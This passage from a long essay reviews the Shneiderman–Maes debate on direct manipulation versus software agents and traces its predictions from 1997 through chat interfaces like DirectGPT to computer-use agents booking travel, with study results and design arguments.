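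Shneiderman was therefore right that unpredictable software weakens people's sense of control, but in this test it did not slow them down. The result on speed is more striking because the random toolbar was an extreme case. Many people thought its behaviour was purposeful and meant to help, much as Koda's poker players had attributed imagined strategies to opponents who all played alike.

The result may not apply to agents that act on their own. The toolbar could not press a button itself, so a bad guess wasted only a moment and users were certain to notice it. The experiment also didn't test the interface without the extra toolbar, so it can't show whether the less accurate toolbars were better than none.

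### When people only monitor

An agent that files mail or books meetings by itself leaves its user to watch for mistakes, and people are bad at this. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automatic systems ran these plants, and a human operator was supposed to take over if something went wrong. She cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

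Operators also need to know what the process is doing before they can control it. Those who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its current state, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. Ballas and Kieras later measured a shorter delay of this kind in their simulated cockpit.

An operator who has spent months monitoring may also be out of practice when the automatic system fails, and handling the failure is likely to take unusual skill. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems, where operators rarely have to step in, might therefore require the most spending on training. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

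Bainbridge also argued that checking can be impossible in principle. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong. She also described a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

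Bainbridge's evidence came from people responsible for dangerous processes, and few mail users need to react within seconds. But her point about rare failures also applies to mail agents, because users have little reason to read the report of an agent that is nearly always right. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies she described persisted.

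Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. They distinguished four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. They wanted designers to consider the effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, as well as the system's reliability and the consequences of errors. A mail agent that files messages without asking automates all four functions. When LookOut found only a rough date, it automated less. It read the message and opened the calendar at the right week, but left the user to choose the time.

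## 1997 to 2022: What people came to use, and which predictions held

Much of the argument between Shneiderman and Maes was about software that did not exist yet, so in 1997 neither could prove the other wrong. By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, many of their forecasts could be checked against 25 years of products.

On stage in 1997, Maes was fairly cautious. Maes, in *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article, had made bolder forecasts, including agents that would shop for their owners. Negroponte was bolder still, and the Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves the wording of several of his claims. These are the main forecasts, with verdicts as of the end of 2022:

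| Forecast | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman: screens should show "4,000 or more items" | January 1997 | Partly held |
| Shneiderman: recording actions in graphical programs is the "greatest opportunity for visual programming" | January 1997 | Partly held |
| Shneiderman: speech will have "important niches" but will not be generally usable | January 1997 | Held |
| Shneiderman: the human-like interface "is not to be the future of computing" | January 1997 | Partly held |
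| Shneiderman's side: most people want control and a sense of accomplishment | March 1997 | Cannot be judged |
| Maes: direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation" | 1995 | Partly held |
| Maes: "We cannot just add more and more sliders and buttons" | January 1997 | Held |
| Maes: agents will appear as "living" entities on the screen | 1995 | Failed |
| Maes: the most successful agents are "pretty much invisible" | January 1997 | Held |
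| Maes: the browser will be the only interface within a year | January 1997 | Failed |
| Negroponte: agents will be the "dominant means" of dealing with computers | 1995 | Failed |
| Negroponte: agents will browse the Net "for most of us" | 1995 | Failed |
| Lanier: advertising will become "the art of controlling agents" | July 1995 | Partly held |

Some of these predictions were closer to hopes. Shneiderman, for example, described what screens should show but gave no date for when they would show it.

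### Spotfire and the telephone

Shneiderman was right about analysts. Chris Ahlberg, who had worked on FilmFinder, turned its field of dots into a commercial product called Spotfire. Users could choose what the axes and the colour and size of the dots represented, so the same program could display any table of data. In the version that Shneiderman and Maes illustrate in their transcript, a larger dot marks a film that won an award. TIBCO, a business software company, bought Spotfire in 2007 for about $195 million. Salesforce bought Tableau, a younger rival of Spotfire, for $15.7 billion in 2019. By then visual analytics, the use of interactive displays to reason about data, was an established field.

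Most other people got fewer objects on their screens. The first iPhone, in 2007, had room for 20 icons, half the number that Shneiderman had complained about. The touch-screen phone was otherwise a success for direct manipulation, because users touched the objects themselves. Pew Research Center surveys found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 85% in 2021.

Those figures count against one of Maes's arguments. In a 1994 passage that the Elon/Pew Predictions Database quotes, she wrote that direct manipulation would have to change if untrained people were to use future computers and networks effectively. Millions of untrained people managed by tapping and dragging. Her forecast about the browser also failed. Much office work eventually moved into the browser, but on phones, many everyday tasks moved out of it and into separate apps.

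Maes was closer to right about sliders. In a 2023 article, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen explains that direct manipulation limits people to a fairly small number of objects, since the screen has to represent everything of interest. Sliders and filter buttons spread to websites that sell houses and flights, where every item has a price and a few other standard fields. To search the Web as a whole, people typed a few words into a search engine and picked from a ranked list. Neither speaker had predicted this in 1997, and it doesn't fit either position very well, because the user starts each search and chooses the words but cannot see most of the pages or how the engine ranked them.

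### Macros for those who wanted them

In his 1997 paper, Shneiderman predicted that the need to let users program by direct manipulation would "undoubtedly" influence software design. A tool for this kind of programming had to let users add conditions, undo mistakes and edit recipes easily. It also had to access the data inside other programs and keep the risk of bugs low.

Several later products met some of these requirements. Apple's Automator, released in 2005, let Mac users assemble a sequence of actions from a visible list. IFTTT, which opened to the public in 2011, let users link a trigger in one online service to an action in another, so that a photograph posted on one site would also appear on a second. By 2016, Blase Ur and colleagues had collected more than 200,000 of these links, called recipes, that users had published. Apple added Shortcuts to the iPhone in 2018. These tools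 are automation rather than agents, as section 1 uses those terms.

Recording user actions, the feature Shneiderman wanted most, was most successful in large companies. Firms such as UiPath, which went public in 2021, sold software that could record an employee's clicks across several programs and repeat them. These recordings tend to break when someone redesigns a screen, so relying on them is risky. In 2022, most ordinary programs still had no record button.

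Negroponte had hoped for something similar. ArtsJournal quotes him as saying he was surprised that the new devices were all about consumption, because he and his colleagues had expected more people to write computer programs. Both camps seem to have overestimated how many people wanted to instruct a computer in detail. This supports Maes's view that many users would rather not do a task at all, however good the interface.

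### How Firefly closed and its method spread

Firefly was the best-known product to come out of Maes's laboratory. In *Intelligent Agent. How Pattie Maes Almost Invented Social Media*, Johnson traces it to HOMR, a music recommendation service that appeared on the Web in late 1994, when almost every other page looked the same to every visitor. Firefly also introduced users to people who shared their taste, and Johnson sees the beginnings of social networks in it.

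In April 1998 Microsoft (1998) announced that it was buying Firefly, calling it a leader in privacy technology. Microsoft praised Firefly for publishing a privacy policy and hiring outside auditors to check its compliance, but did not use the word "agent" in the announcement. Microsoft disclosed no price, but Internet News' *Microsoft to Acquire Firefly* (1998) cites reports of less than $40 million and says that Firefly's performance had not always met expectations. Microsoft closed the Firefly site in August 1999. By then fewer people were using it, according to Tech Monitor, and Microsoft had moved the technology and the engineers to Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one account.

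The privacy promise did little better. According to a list of news items in EPIC's *Sign Out of Passport!*, Microsoft settled Federal Trade Commission charges in August 2002 that it had made false security and privacy promises about Passport. By February 2004 there had been no significant development of Passport for more than two years, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Passport Role Scaled Back* (2004).

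Meanwhile, collaborative filtering, the method behind Firefly, spread. When Firefly was about to close, Slashdot's *Microsoft Closing Firefly* noted that Amazon and the music shop CDNow were already using it. Amazon looked for products that the same customers tended to buy, rather than for people with similar taste as Firefly had, and prepared a list of related products in advance. This made recommendations fast enough for a shop with millions of customers. Being a shop probably helped Amazon more than the mathematics did, because it could learn from purchases people were making anyway, while Firefly had to persuade people to come and rate things.

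In 2015 two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, wrote that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people watched. This is the company's own estimate, and "influenced" is vague when almost every film on the screen is a recommendation. Still, the figure is strong evidence for Maes's claim that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes.

### The spam filter, a mail agent that worked

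The spam filter is the everyday tool most like the 1993 mail agent. It learns from examples, including messages users report, and moves mail without asking. According to Google's own figures from 2015, spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox, and less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder.

The spam filter succeeded under conditions that Maes and Kozierok had not expected. They had wanted learning agents only where users differ, but people mostly agree about spam. That agreement helped because a filter can learn from millions of users at once and protect a new user from the first day. Programmers could not build in the knowledge once, because spammers kept changing their messages. The filter also avoids the slow start that was supposed to build trust. Users trust it without having watched it learn, perhaps because a mistake usually does little harm and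 they can look in the spam folder.

Agents that spend money made less progress, and in 2022 hardly anyone had a program that decided what to buy. In 1995 Maes expected some agents to have the authority to shop. eBay offered a simple version, automatic bidding, which raises a buyer's bid up to a limit they set. Like Kasbah, it follows a rule its user can understand.

### Ranked feeds and whose agent they are

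A social network's feed shows posts in an order that software chooses for each user. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and Twitter and Instagram began to replace chronological order with ranking in 2016. A typical ranking program predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, and then calculates:

score of a post = sum over possible responses of (probability of the response × value the company gives it)

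Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 15. A user has a 10% chance of liking an angry post about parking and a 1% chance of commenting on it, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. She has a 20% chance of liking her cousin's holiday photograph but only a 0.1% chance of commenting, so it scores 0.20 + 0.015 = 0.215. The parking post ranks first, although she is twice as likely to like the photograph. If the company cut the value of a comment to 5 points, the photograph would rank first, with 0.205 to the parking post's 0.15.

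The calculation that ranks a feed is close to Horvitz's rule for LookOut, which also multiplied probabilities by values. But LookOut let users set the values. In a feed the company sets them, and it may care more about how long users stay than about what they would want on reflection.

A ranked feed fits Maes's definition of a software agent because it is personalised, offers things unasked, runs continuously and adapts. But she meant a program that acts on the user's behalf, and a feed also acts for the company that owns it and for that company's advertisers. Her forecast about delegation was therefore only partly right. People did let software choose what they saw, but many never decided to, and information overload was only one reason it happened.

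For the same reason, the popularity of feeds does not establish what people want. ACM (1997), the computing society behind the March debate, said Shneiderman's side believed that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Usage figures show what people put up with, but people might choose differently if control took no effort.

Lanier's 1995 forecast of an arms race between advertisers and agents only partly held. Search engine optimisation, the business of designing pages and links to rank higher, resembles that race. But Lanier had pictured agents that worked for consumers, whereas the largest ranking programs belonged to companies that sold advertising. Advertisers could therefore buy a place, and they still had to persuade the people who saw their advertisements.

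### Why agents did not browse the Web for people

In a 1995 *Wired* column archived by Elon University, Negroponte predicted that browsing the Net would be almost as uncommon as using a library was then. He was more cautious, and more accurate, in *Being Digital* the same year, where he wrote that browsing would not go away, according to an extract in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database.

Web traffic from bots, programs that perform automated tasks, gives the bolder version little support, because few bots were working for one person. *Humans Now Account for Less Than 40% of Web Traffic* (Rosenberg, 2013) reported that bots produced most visits to websites, but the bots included malicious programs and the crawlers that search engines use to index pages. A search engine's crawler reads pages so that people don't have to, but people still open the results and read those themselves.

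### Speech, and characters without faces

Others were more optimistic about speech than Shneiderman. *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, a review from the 1990s, described growing optimism that people would soon talk to computers far more, but warned that researchers still knew too little about how people speak to machines. Shneiderman (2000) explained his doubts in *The Limits of Speech Recognition*. In a 1993 study, he and his students tested voice commands in a word processor with 16 people. For most of the 18 tasks, voice saved between 12% and 30% of the time, because people could leave their hands on the keyboard. In one task, they had to memorise mathematical symbols, move down a page and type the symbols from memory. People who said "page down" had more trouble than those who used the mouse, and kept scrolling back to look again.

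This was the evidence behind his claim in the 1997 debate that speaking competes with thinking for short-term memory. By 2000 he thought speech might also suit routine telephone services such as banking, as well as people whose hands or eyes are busy.

Apple released Siri in 2011 and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. Both became widely used, but for a narrow range of tasks. Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues (2019) studied the logs of 170 people who used Alexa or Google Home, and found that these users mostly played music, looked things up and controlled devices such as lights. In 2018 the technology news site *The Information* reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year. Asking for a ten-minute timer while cooking fits Shneiderman's account, because the cook's hands are wet and she doesn't need to hold anything in mind while she speaks.

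His forecast about human-like interfaces was less accurate. Animated faces largely disappeared from office software, as did Maes's vision of "living" entities on the screen. But Siri and Alexa had names, voices and a stock of jokes. The experiments by Nass and colleagues suggest that a voice alone is enough to make people respond socially, so designers who added speech also added some human likeness, even if they didn't want to.

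### Did direct manipulation win the surface and agents the rest?

People often summarise this history by saying that direct manipulation prevailed in the interface users see, while agents prevailed in the software behind it. This is close to the two levels that Shneiderman distinguished in 1997. Knouf, a student at MIT, drew a similar conclusion from the debate in 2005, arguing that users should see only the results of an agent's work and handle them by direct manipulation.

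The summary fits the spam filter well. The filter learns out of sight, while the user sees an ordinary mailbox and can drag a misfiled message back. The summary fits search less well, since typing words into a box is hardly direct manipulation, and speech is even further from it.

The summary is misleading for feeds. Scrolling and tapping are direct enough, but the software has already decided which posts the user will see. This breaks Shneiderman's conditions on visibility and prediction. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues reported that 25 of the 40 Facebook users they studied did not know that software filtered their feeds. Some had wrongly assumed that friends whose posts were missing had chosen to exclude them.

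### The verdicts that language models reopened

Shneiderman's strongest evidence against natural language in 1997 was a list of products that had disappeared: Q&A and Intellect, which let people question a database in English, and Lotus HAL, which did the same for spreadsheets. He called direct manipulation the surviving technology, and his judgment looked sound for another 25 years. Then, in October 2025, OpenAI said that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Typed conversation has now succeeded as a product, but it hasn't replaced direct manipulation, since most of those people still reach it through a screen full of icons.

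The outcome for speech is less certain. Language models can handle loosely worded requests that the first Siri could not, which removes one reason people used speech mainly for timers and music. But they do not reduce the competition between speaking and thinking that Shneiderman measured in 1993. If he was right about that, people will talk to computers more than they did but still prefer to type or point when a problem is hard.

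## 2022 to 2026: Chat interfaces and direct manipulation for language models

ChatGPT gave its users an empty box to type in, much as a command line does, but they had no syntax to learn because the model accepted ordinary sentences. Several of Shneiderman's complaints about typed commands still applied to typed requests, and researchers began to build direct manipulation interfaces for language models.

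### The case against the empty box

Suppose a writer wants a synonym for one word in a 250-word passage. In a word processor, she can double-click the word. In a chat, she has to describe which word she means, ask for the synonym and tell the model to leave everything else alone. If the model then writes out the whole passage again, she has to read it to see what changed.

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) lists further problems. A slight rewording can produce a very different result, and models sometimes ignored instructions not to do something. A mistake stays in the conversation, where it can affect later answers. A typed request also ties an action to one object, so the writer has to edit the request before using it on another word.

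Chat also hides what the program can do. Xie and Xie (2026), in *Software as Content*, point out that a user can type almost anything, but only a few requests are useful, and nothing on the screen shows her which. If she asks for a comparison of hire cars, she may get paragraphs when a table would be clearer, and the answer soon scrolls out of sight. Nielsen, in *Intent by Discovery*, adds that about half the population of rich countries has low literacy, and that writing a description is harder than reading one. He regards the existence of "prompt engineering", wording requests so that models respond well, as evidence of bad design.

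### The gulf of envisioning

In Norman's seven stages of action, a user sets a goal, forms an intention, and then chooses actions. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that interface research mostly took the intention stage for granted. Designers rarely ask how a user who clicks "Bold" came to want bold type. With a language model, stating the intention is nearly all the user does, so a vague intention harms the result much more. The paper defines the "gulf of envisioning" as the distance between a user's initial intention and a request that would produce a good result.

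One of their examples is a toast for Taylor's retirement party. "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably produce something generic. To get a better one, the user has to close three gaps:

- **Capability.** She must work out what the task involves in enough detail for the model to do it. If she wrote the toast herself, she would discover much of this along the way, perhaps by remembering a story about golf.
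- **Instruction.** She must find words that convey what she wants to the model, although small differences in wording can change the result.
- **Intentionality.** She must know what to expect. If she has not thought about what the toast should contain, she has little to judge it against.

A better display can fix the older gulf of evaluation, which comes from unclear feedback, but the intentionality gap can remain even when the feedback is clear. For example, the user can read the whole toast and still not know whether it is good enough.

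Users could try to bridge the gulf of envisioning by asking for a draft and then improving it, but Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people become attached to the first version they see and polish it instead of considering others. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to any program that supplies a finished draft, whether the user typed a request or pressed a button. The gulf of envisioning is therefore a better argument against skipping the planning than against typing requests.

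Researchers also differ on whether the problem needs its own name. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats unclear preferences as part of the gulf of execution.

### What chat does well

Subramonyam and colleagues concede that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users no longer have to learn menus or translate their intentions into commands a program accepts. Users can also make a far wider range of requests than any set of buttons could cover. For example, anyone can ask for an appliance's instructions to be rewritten for a five-year-old, a command few designers would provide. And users can state a goal without knowing the steps to reach it.

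Language also works well for describing whole classes of things, which Hutchins and colleagues found in 1985 was difficult to do with pictures. Masson and colleagues accept that typing "all red circles" may be easier than clicking each one.

Kim and Kim (2026) suggest in *ABRA* that whether chat or direct manipulation works better depends on how easily the user can put her intention into words. "Change this story to the future tense" is short and clear, so pointing would add little. Describing where a line in a drawing should bend is much harder, and a user who can see the place would rather touch it.

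### How DirectGPT combines pointing and typing

DirectGPT adds direct manipulation to a version of ChatGPT. It keeps the text, program code or picture in a fixed place on the screen and updates it after each request. The user can still type a request that applies to everything, but she can also do the following:

1. **Select an object, then type.** She selects "a White Rabbit" in a story and types "add description of its tail". The software asks the model to rewrite only the selected words and pastes the answer into the story. The model also receives the rest of the passage, with a blank where the selection was, so that the new words fit.
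2. **Point inside a request.** She types "draw a black line from here to there", then drags a petal of a flower onto "here" and a spot in the picture onto "there". The software replaces these words with the petal's identifier and the coordinates of the spot.
3. **Reuse a request.** After she has asked for a synonym, a "synonym" button appears in a toolbar. She can click it and then click other words. The request for a line becomes a button with two blanks, which she fills by clicking in the picture.
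4. **Undo.** One command restores the previous version, even if the request changed several objects at once.

The first technique is the most important because DirectGPT itself prevents words outside the selection from changing, instead of relying on the model to leave them alone. The user still can't predict exactly how the model will describe the rabbit's tail, but she knows where any change will appear.

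Language models take a few seconds to respond, so DirectGPT cannot meet Shneiderman's requirement that the effect of an action appear immediately. While the user waits, the objects she has selected or mentioned pulse, and she can stop the model if the wrong ones are pulsing. The pulsing can mislead her, though. If she drags one circle into a request to turn every other circle blue, the circle that pulses is the one that should stay the same.

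### The experiment with DirectGPT

Masson and colleagues compared DirectGPT with a replica of ChatGPT that used the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Twelve people each did 12 tasks with each interface. They edited passages from novels, short JavaScript programs and simple drawings, with up to three minutes for each task.

| Average | DirectGPT | Replica of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
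| Requests per task | 1.90 | 3.67 |
| Words per request | 5.83 | 19.98 |
| Tasks that reached the time limit | 8% | 35% |
| Closeness to the target, as users rated it (1 to 5) | 4.84 | 3.89 |
| Score on a standard usability questionnaire (0 to 100) | 92 | 53 |

People were faster with DirectGPT partly because a model takes less time to rewrite a word than a page. Even without counting the model's response time, they were 46 seconds faster than with chat. DirectGPT's real advantage on these tasks was probably larger than the table shows, because the time limit cut off so many attempts with chat.

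However, the tasks favoured DirectGPT, because three-quarters of them called for changes to particular parts of the text, code or drawing. Participants also saw the result they had to produce, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. The experiment therefore could not test whether DirectGPT narrows the gulf of envisioning. All 12 participants had programming experience and had used ChatGPT before.

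DirectGPT's benefits also depended on the material. People rated their results closer to the target with DirectGPT by 1.58 points for text and 1.17 for drawings, but by a statistically insignificant 0.10 for code, though they still edited code 27 seconds faster with it. Participants explained that code's clear structure makes it easy to refer to, so they could write "the first inner for loop". Prose has paragraphs and sentences, but one participant called describing a place in them "horrible". This fits Kim and Kim's rule fairly well.

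Eight participants wrote to the chat version as if to a person. They said please, thanked it or praised it before pointing out a mistake. They did not do this with DirectGPT, although both versions used the same model. One said DirectGPT felt like a tool and not like an assistant, the contrast that Johnson and Roberts had drawn in 1989. DirectGPT also accepts natural language, so the habit of treating software as a person may depend more on the conversational format than on the use of words.

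### Would a better model make pointing unnecessary?

GPT-3.5's mistakes made some of the chat tasks harder. When participants asked the model to remove the nose from a smiley face, it often removed the eyes as well. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, which might narrow the gap between the two interfaces.

Masson and colleagues doubt that it would disappear. They cite earlier experiments in which a hidden person played the part of a system that understood everything, and people still preferred to combine pointing with speech, especially when an object was hard to describe. With a perfect model, the writer would still have to describe which word she means. She could skip rereading the passage only if she trusted the model enough not to check it.

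In *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, a proposal for a workshop on combining agents with direct manipulation, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) also argue that better algorithms alone cannot fix unpredictable output and a lack of transparency. Lieberman had built the web agent Letizia, so this argument was not limited to longtime opponents of agents. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that narrowing the gulf of envisioning requires both better interfaces and models that understand their users better.

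### Brushes for text and sliders for tone

DirectGPT lets people point at words, but they must still type how to change those words. *Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2024) borrows more of its controls from drawing software, treating words like pixels and tones like colours. A user can pick a tone from a palette and brush it onto a sentence, drag a passage to shorten or expand it, combine two passages, or keep alternative versions in layers. Participants edited text more successfully with Textoshop than with existing tools and preferred it.

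Zhang and colleagues generate controls from the user's own request, so the user isn't limited to a palette of tones that the designers thought of. For example, a user might type "Write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs" comparing the price and hardware of two phones, and ask for a table. The software turns "funny" into a slider, "3 paragraphs" into a counter, the points of comparison into a menu and the table into an on-off switch. The user can also select any other phrase and choose a control for it.

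Textoshop sets the strength of a tone by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a number on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the probability of each possible next word as the model writes. This also lets the software estimate which words each control has influenced, so it highlights the jokes when the user points at the "funny" slider. The slider narrows the gulf of execution because the user no longer has to alternate between asking for "more concise" and "not that concise", and the highlighting narrows the gulf of evaluation.

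Zhang and colleagues compared this system with plain typed requests in a study of 12 people who revised texts towards set preferences. People matched the preferences more precisely with the controls and found the system more transparent and easier to control. Like the DirectGPT study, this one measured how well people reached a target they already had. A slider might also help people discover what they want by letting them compare several settings, but testing that would require a different study.

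### Applications in place of answers

Some systems have the model build a small application in response to a request. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) compared such applications with ordinary chat answers, including answers from Claude 3.7. People preferred the application for 80% of detailed requests and 73% of concise ones. A few preferred chat because they already knew how to use it. These figures measure preference, and people may prefer an impressive interface that doesn't help them finish a task sooner. Xie and Xie describe a study that measured performance with another system, GenerativeGUI, which added generated controls to a chat. People finished faster and with less mental effort than with text alone, but the controls could make the exchange less effective when they offered too few options.

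Xie and Xie object that in most such systems the user can only look at the application, and has to go back to the chat to describe any change she wants. In their own design, a user looking for a hire car, for example, works with filters and buttons that an agent has made for that search. Each click sends the agent an instruction, and the agent updates the application, which gradually comes to fit her task. She can still type when no button does what she wants. Xie and Xie tried the system on examples of choosing, exploring and carrying out tasks. These show that the system can be built, but not whether people do better with it than with chat.

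An application that keeps changing could also bring back a problem seen in the experiments on adaptive menus and toolbars, where people did best when the familiar layout stayed in place. *MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) took a more conservative approach to booking cinema tickets, with an agent that detects the user's preferences and adjusts a fixed set of screens. If a user needs an IMAX cinema and would like a nearby one, the agent hides the cinemas without IMAX and sorts the rest by distance. If a later choice is impossible, it suggests which step to go back to. Maes had suggested something similar for FilmFinder in 1997.

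Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO with 33 people, comparing it with a chat that already contained buttons, calendars and seat maps rather than with plain chat. With MAESTRO, people's final bookings broke fewer of their firm requirements, and they made fewer unsuitable choices while booking. They were not significantly faster or more likely to complete the task successfully. MAESTRO also remembered preferences and had a panel that stayed in view, which the other chat did not, so the study cannot show which feature helped. Speaking instead of typing made people more engaged but added to their mental burden, partly because they had to wait for their turn.

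It is harder to say whether ABRA, Kim and Kim's system, counts as direct manipulation, because it combines visible objects and physical actions with some of the unpredictability of an agent. Its agents display tables and diagrams that users can edit, and an agent decides what some of the edits mean. In a demonstration about football, the user shortened "Forward" to "FW" in one cell of a table, and the agent proposed doing the same throughout the column. When she drew a line between two teams that could not have met in the tournament, the agent rejected it. Both responses are helpful, but the user can no longer be sure that the same action will always have the same effect.

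Kim and Kim tested the agents but not the users. The models produced valid updates to their own displays in 98% to 100% of runs. When they had to operate another agent's display, the rate ranged from 67% for GPT-5.4-mini to 100% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Shneiderman's control panels

Shneiderman made his own proposal in a keynote on 23 March 2026 at CHIIR, a conference in Seattle on how people search for information. He called for "compact control panels" and tools that let people explore alternatives quickly, according to the abstract (CHIIR, 2026). Shah and White (2026), in *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction*, confirm that he applied these principles to generative AI, which he called "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed".

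Shneiderman (2026) describes the design in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, sent to his mailing list a week later. Users start with a typed request, and a panel beside it shows other possibilities. They can then refine the request by changing the words or using buttons, menus, checkboxes and sliders. Shneiderman wrote that ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles and that most users did not know about them, though he gave no figures for users' awareness. His mock-up displays some of the goals, styles, tones and formats users could choose, and it removes any suggestion of a human-like agent.

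The panel addresses the complaint that people have to recall what is possible, since recognising an option is usually easier than remembering it. It should help most with the form of an answer. Shneiderman's other examples were websites for booking restaurants, flights and hotels, where every item has a price, a time or a place. A general chatbot has no such fixed list, and a panel showing everything it could do would be unusable. Zhang and colleagues generate controls from each request, which is a possible solution, and their experiment is better evidence for Shneiderman's idea than his own note, which reports no test.

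Shneiderman would also let AI set the defaults, adjust the panel to the context and make recommendations. Users would see the panel adapt, which is a change of emphasis from 1997, when he wanted adaptation kept out of their view.

Chirag Shah, one of the conference's chairs, partly disagreed with Shneiderman's description of AI as just a tool, replying that a hammer does not change what its users think they know. He also suggested a competition to build a search interface measurably better for learning than a blank box, which would supply the missing evidence. Shneiderman and Maes are due to debate again on 4 November 2026 at the UIST conference in Detroit.

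### Nielsen's case for stating the outcome

Nielsen agrees that chat is a poor interface and calls its loss of direct manipulation a major regression. But he thinks the more important change is that users now state the result they want and leave the steps to the system. In his view, this is the first new way of using computers in 60 years, and the move from typed commands to clicking was small by comparison.

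He argues that a usable request has three parts: the outcome, the constraints and the limits on what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" is incomplete unless the user also specifies the budget, which meetings cannot move and whether the system may buy tickets. The user then supervises the software instead of operating it, and uses the screen mainly to inspect and correct work the system has done elsewhere.

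Shneiderman's panel helps users make each choice, while Nielsen wants them to make fewer choices and check the result. Nielsen expects direct manipulation to survive at a higher level, where people will rearrange plans by dragging the stages of a journey into a new order. Dragging would be familiar, but users could not always reverse its effects, and Nielsen notes that undoing is harder once a system has sent an email or booked a ticket.

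Nielsen also doubts that people always know what they want, so he proposes that systems show them alternatives and let them choose. This addresses the gulf of envisioning better than asking users for a complete request at the start. It also brings back a lot of looking and selecting, which makes his position closer to Shneiderman's than his talk of a new era suggests. He offers forecasts and design advice, but no experiment that compares the two approaches.

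### The return of the command line

Programmers have gone back to the text terminal, which direct manipulation was supposed to replace. In tools such as Claude Code, they type a request, and an agent lists the files it has read, the changes it proposes and the tests it has run. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) argues that the terminal suits people and agents working together for three reasons. Language models read and write text, so they don't have to interpret a picture of the screen. People can read the same text, which explains and records what the agent did. They can also give instructions in ordinary language, so they no longer have to remember commands.

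The argument about commands is strong because it removes Shneiderman's main objection to the command line. These tools also avoid one of the worst faults of chat. They can show only the changed lines and ask for approval before saving them, so the programmer does not have to reread the whole file.

A stream of text may not be transparent to everyone. A programmer can judge a proposed change to the code, but someone who does not program may understand only her own request. De Masi draws mainly on software development, where the work is already text and the users are experts. DirectGPT had a small effect on the quality of code edits, which suggests that pointing helps less with code than with other work. De Masi accepts that visual design and spatial tasks need more than text. He proposes an experiment in which each participant would supervise the same task through both a readable text stream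 and a replay of the agent's actions on a graphical screen. Researchers would compare how accurately people stepped in, how well their trust matched the agent's reliability and how the task turned out.

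## 2025 to 2026: Handing tasks to agents that operate computers

On her last slide in the January 1997 debate, Maes set two conditions for agents: users must be able to understand them and must never feel out of control. Most of her agents filed mail or recommended web pages, so a user who misjudged them lost little. A computer-use agent can fill in forms, send messages and spend money, often while its user is doing something else. A chat user can see the whole answer, but someone whose agent has spent ten minutes on other people's websites has to work out what happened from a report, a list of steps or a picture of its screen.

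### One trip, from request to receipt

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon, spend no more than $1,200 and tell the organisers when she will arrive. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that would give her most of the controls she could want. She could edit the agent's plan before it starts, pause the agent, take over its browser, and approve or refuse certain actions.

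Whether a user can undo what an agent has done depends on the action. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, distinguish reversible actions, such as clearing a draft, from irreversible ones, such as making a final payment. They call an action "compensatable" if a further action can offset its effects without erasing them, as when someone sends a correction after a mistaken message.

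| Step | What she can do | What she can undo |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts a plan | Edit, accept or reject it | Everything: nothing has happened yet |
| It searches for flights and hotels | Watch, pause it or take over the browser | Almost everything |
| It picks a flight | Ask about the others, if she knows there were any | The choice, until it pays |
| It enters her passport number | Approve this, or type the number herself | Nothing: the airline's website now has it |
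| It pays | Approve or refuse | A refundable booking, by cancelling it |
| It emails the organisers | Check the message first | Nothing, but she can send a correction |
| It reports that it has finished | Compare the report with the tickets | Only what the earlier steps left open |

Cancelling is weaker than the undo command Shneiderman wanted in 1983. She may get a full refund, but if fares have risen, she can't choose again at the old prices. Pausing also has limits. In TaskVM, built by Yang and colleagues, a pause halts the agent at its current step. If the user then changes the task, the software discards any action proposed under the old instructions, but it cannot take back actions the agent has already taken.

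The choice of flight is probably the easiest step to overlook. Selecting a flight changes nothing outside the browser, so a system that seeks her approval only for irreversible actions will not seek it here. When the agent requests approval to pay $640, she sees only the flight it chose and doesn't learn that a direct one cost $10 more.

### Did people understand what the agent was doing?

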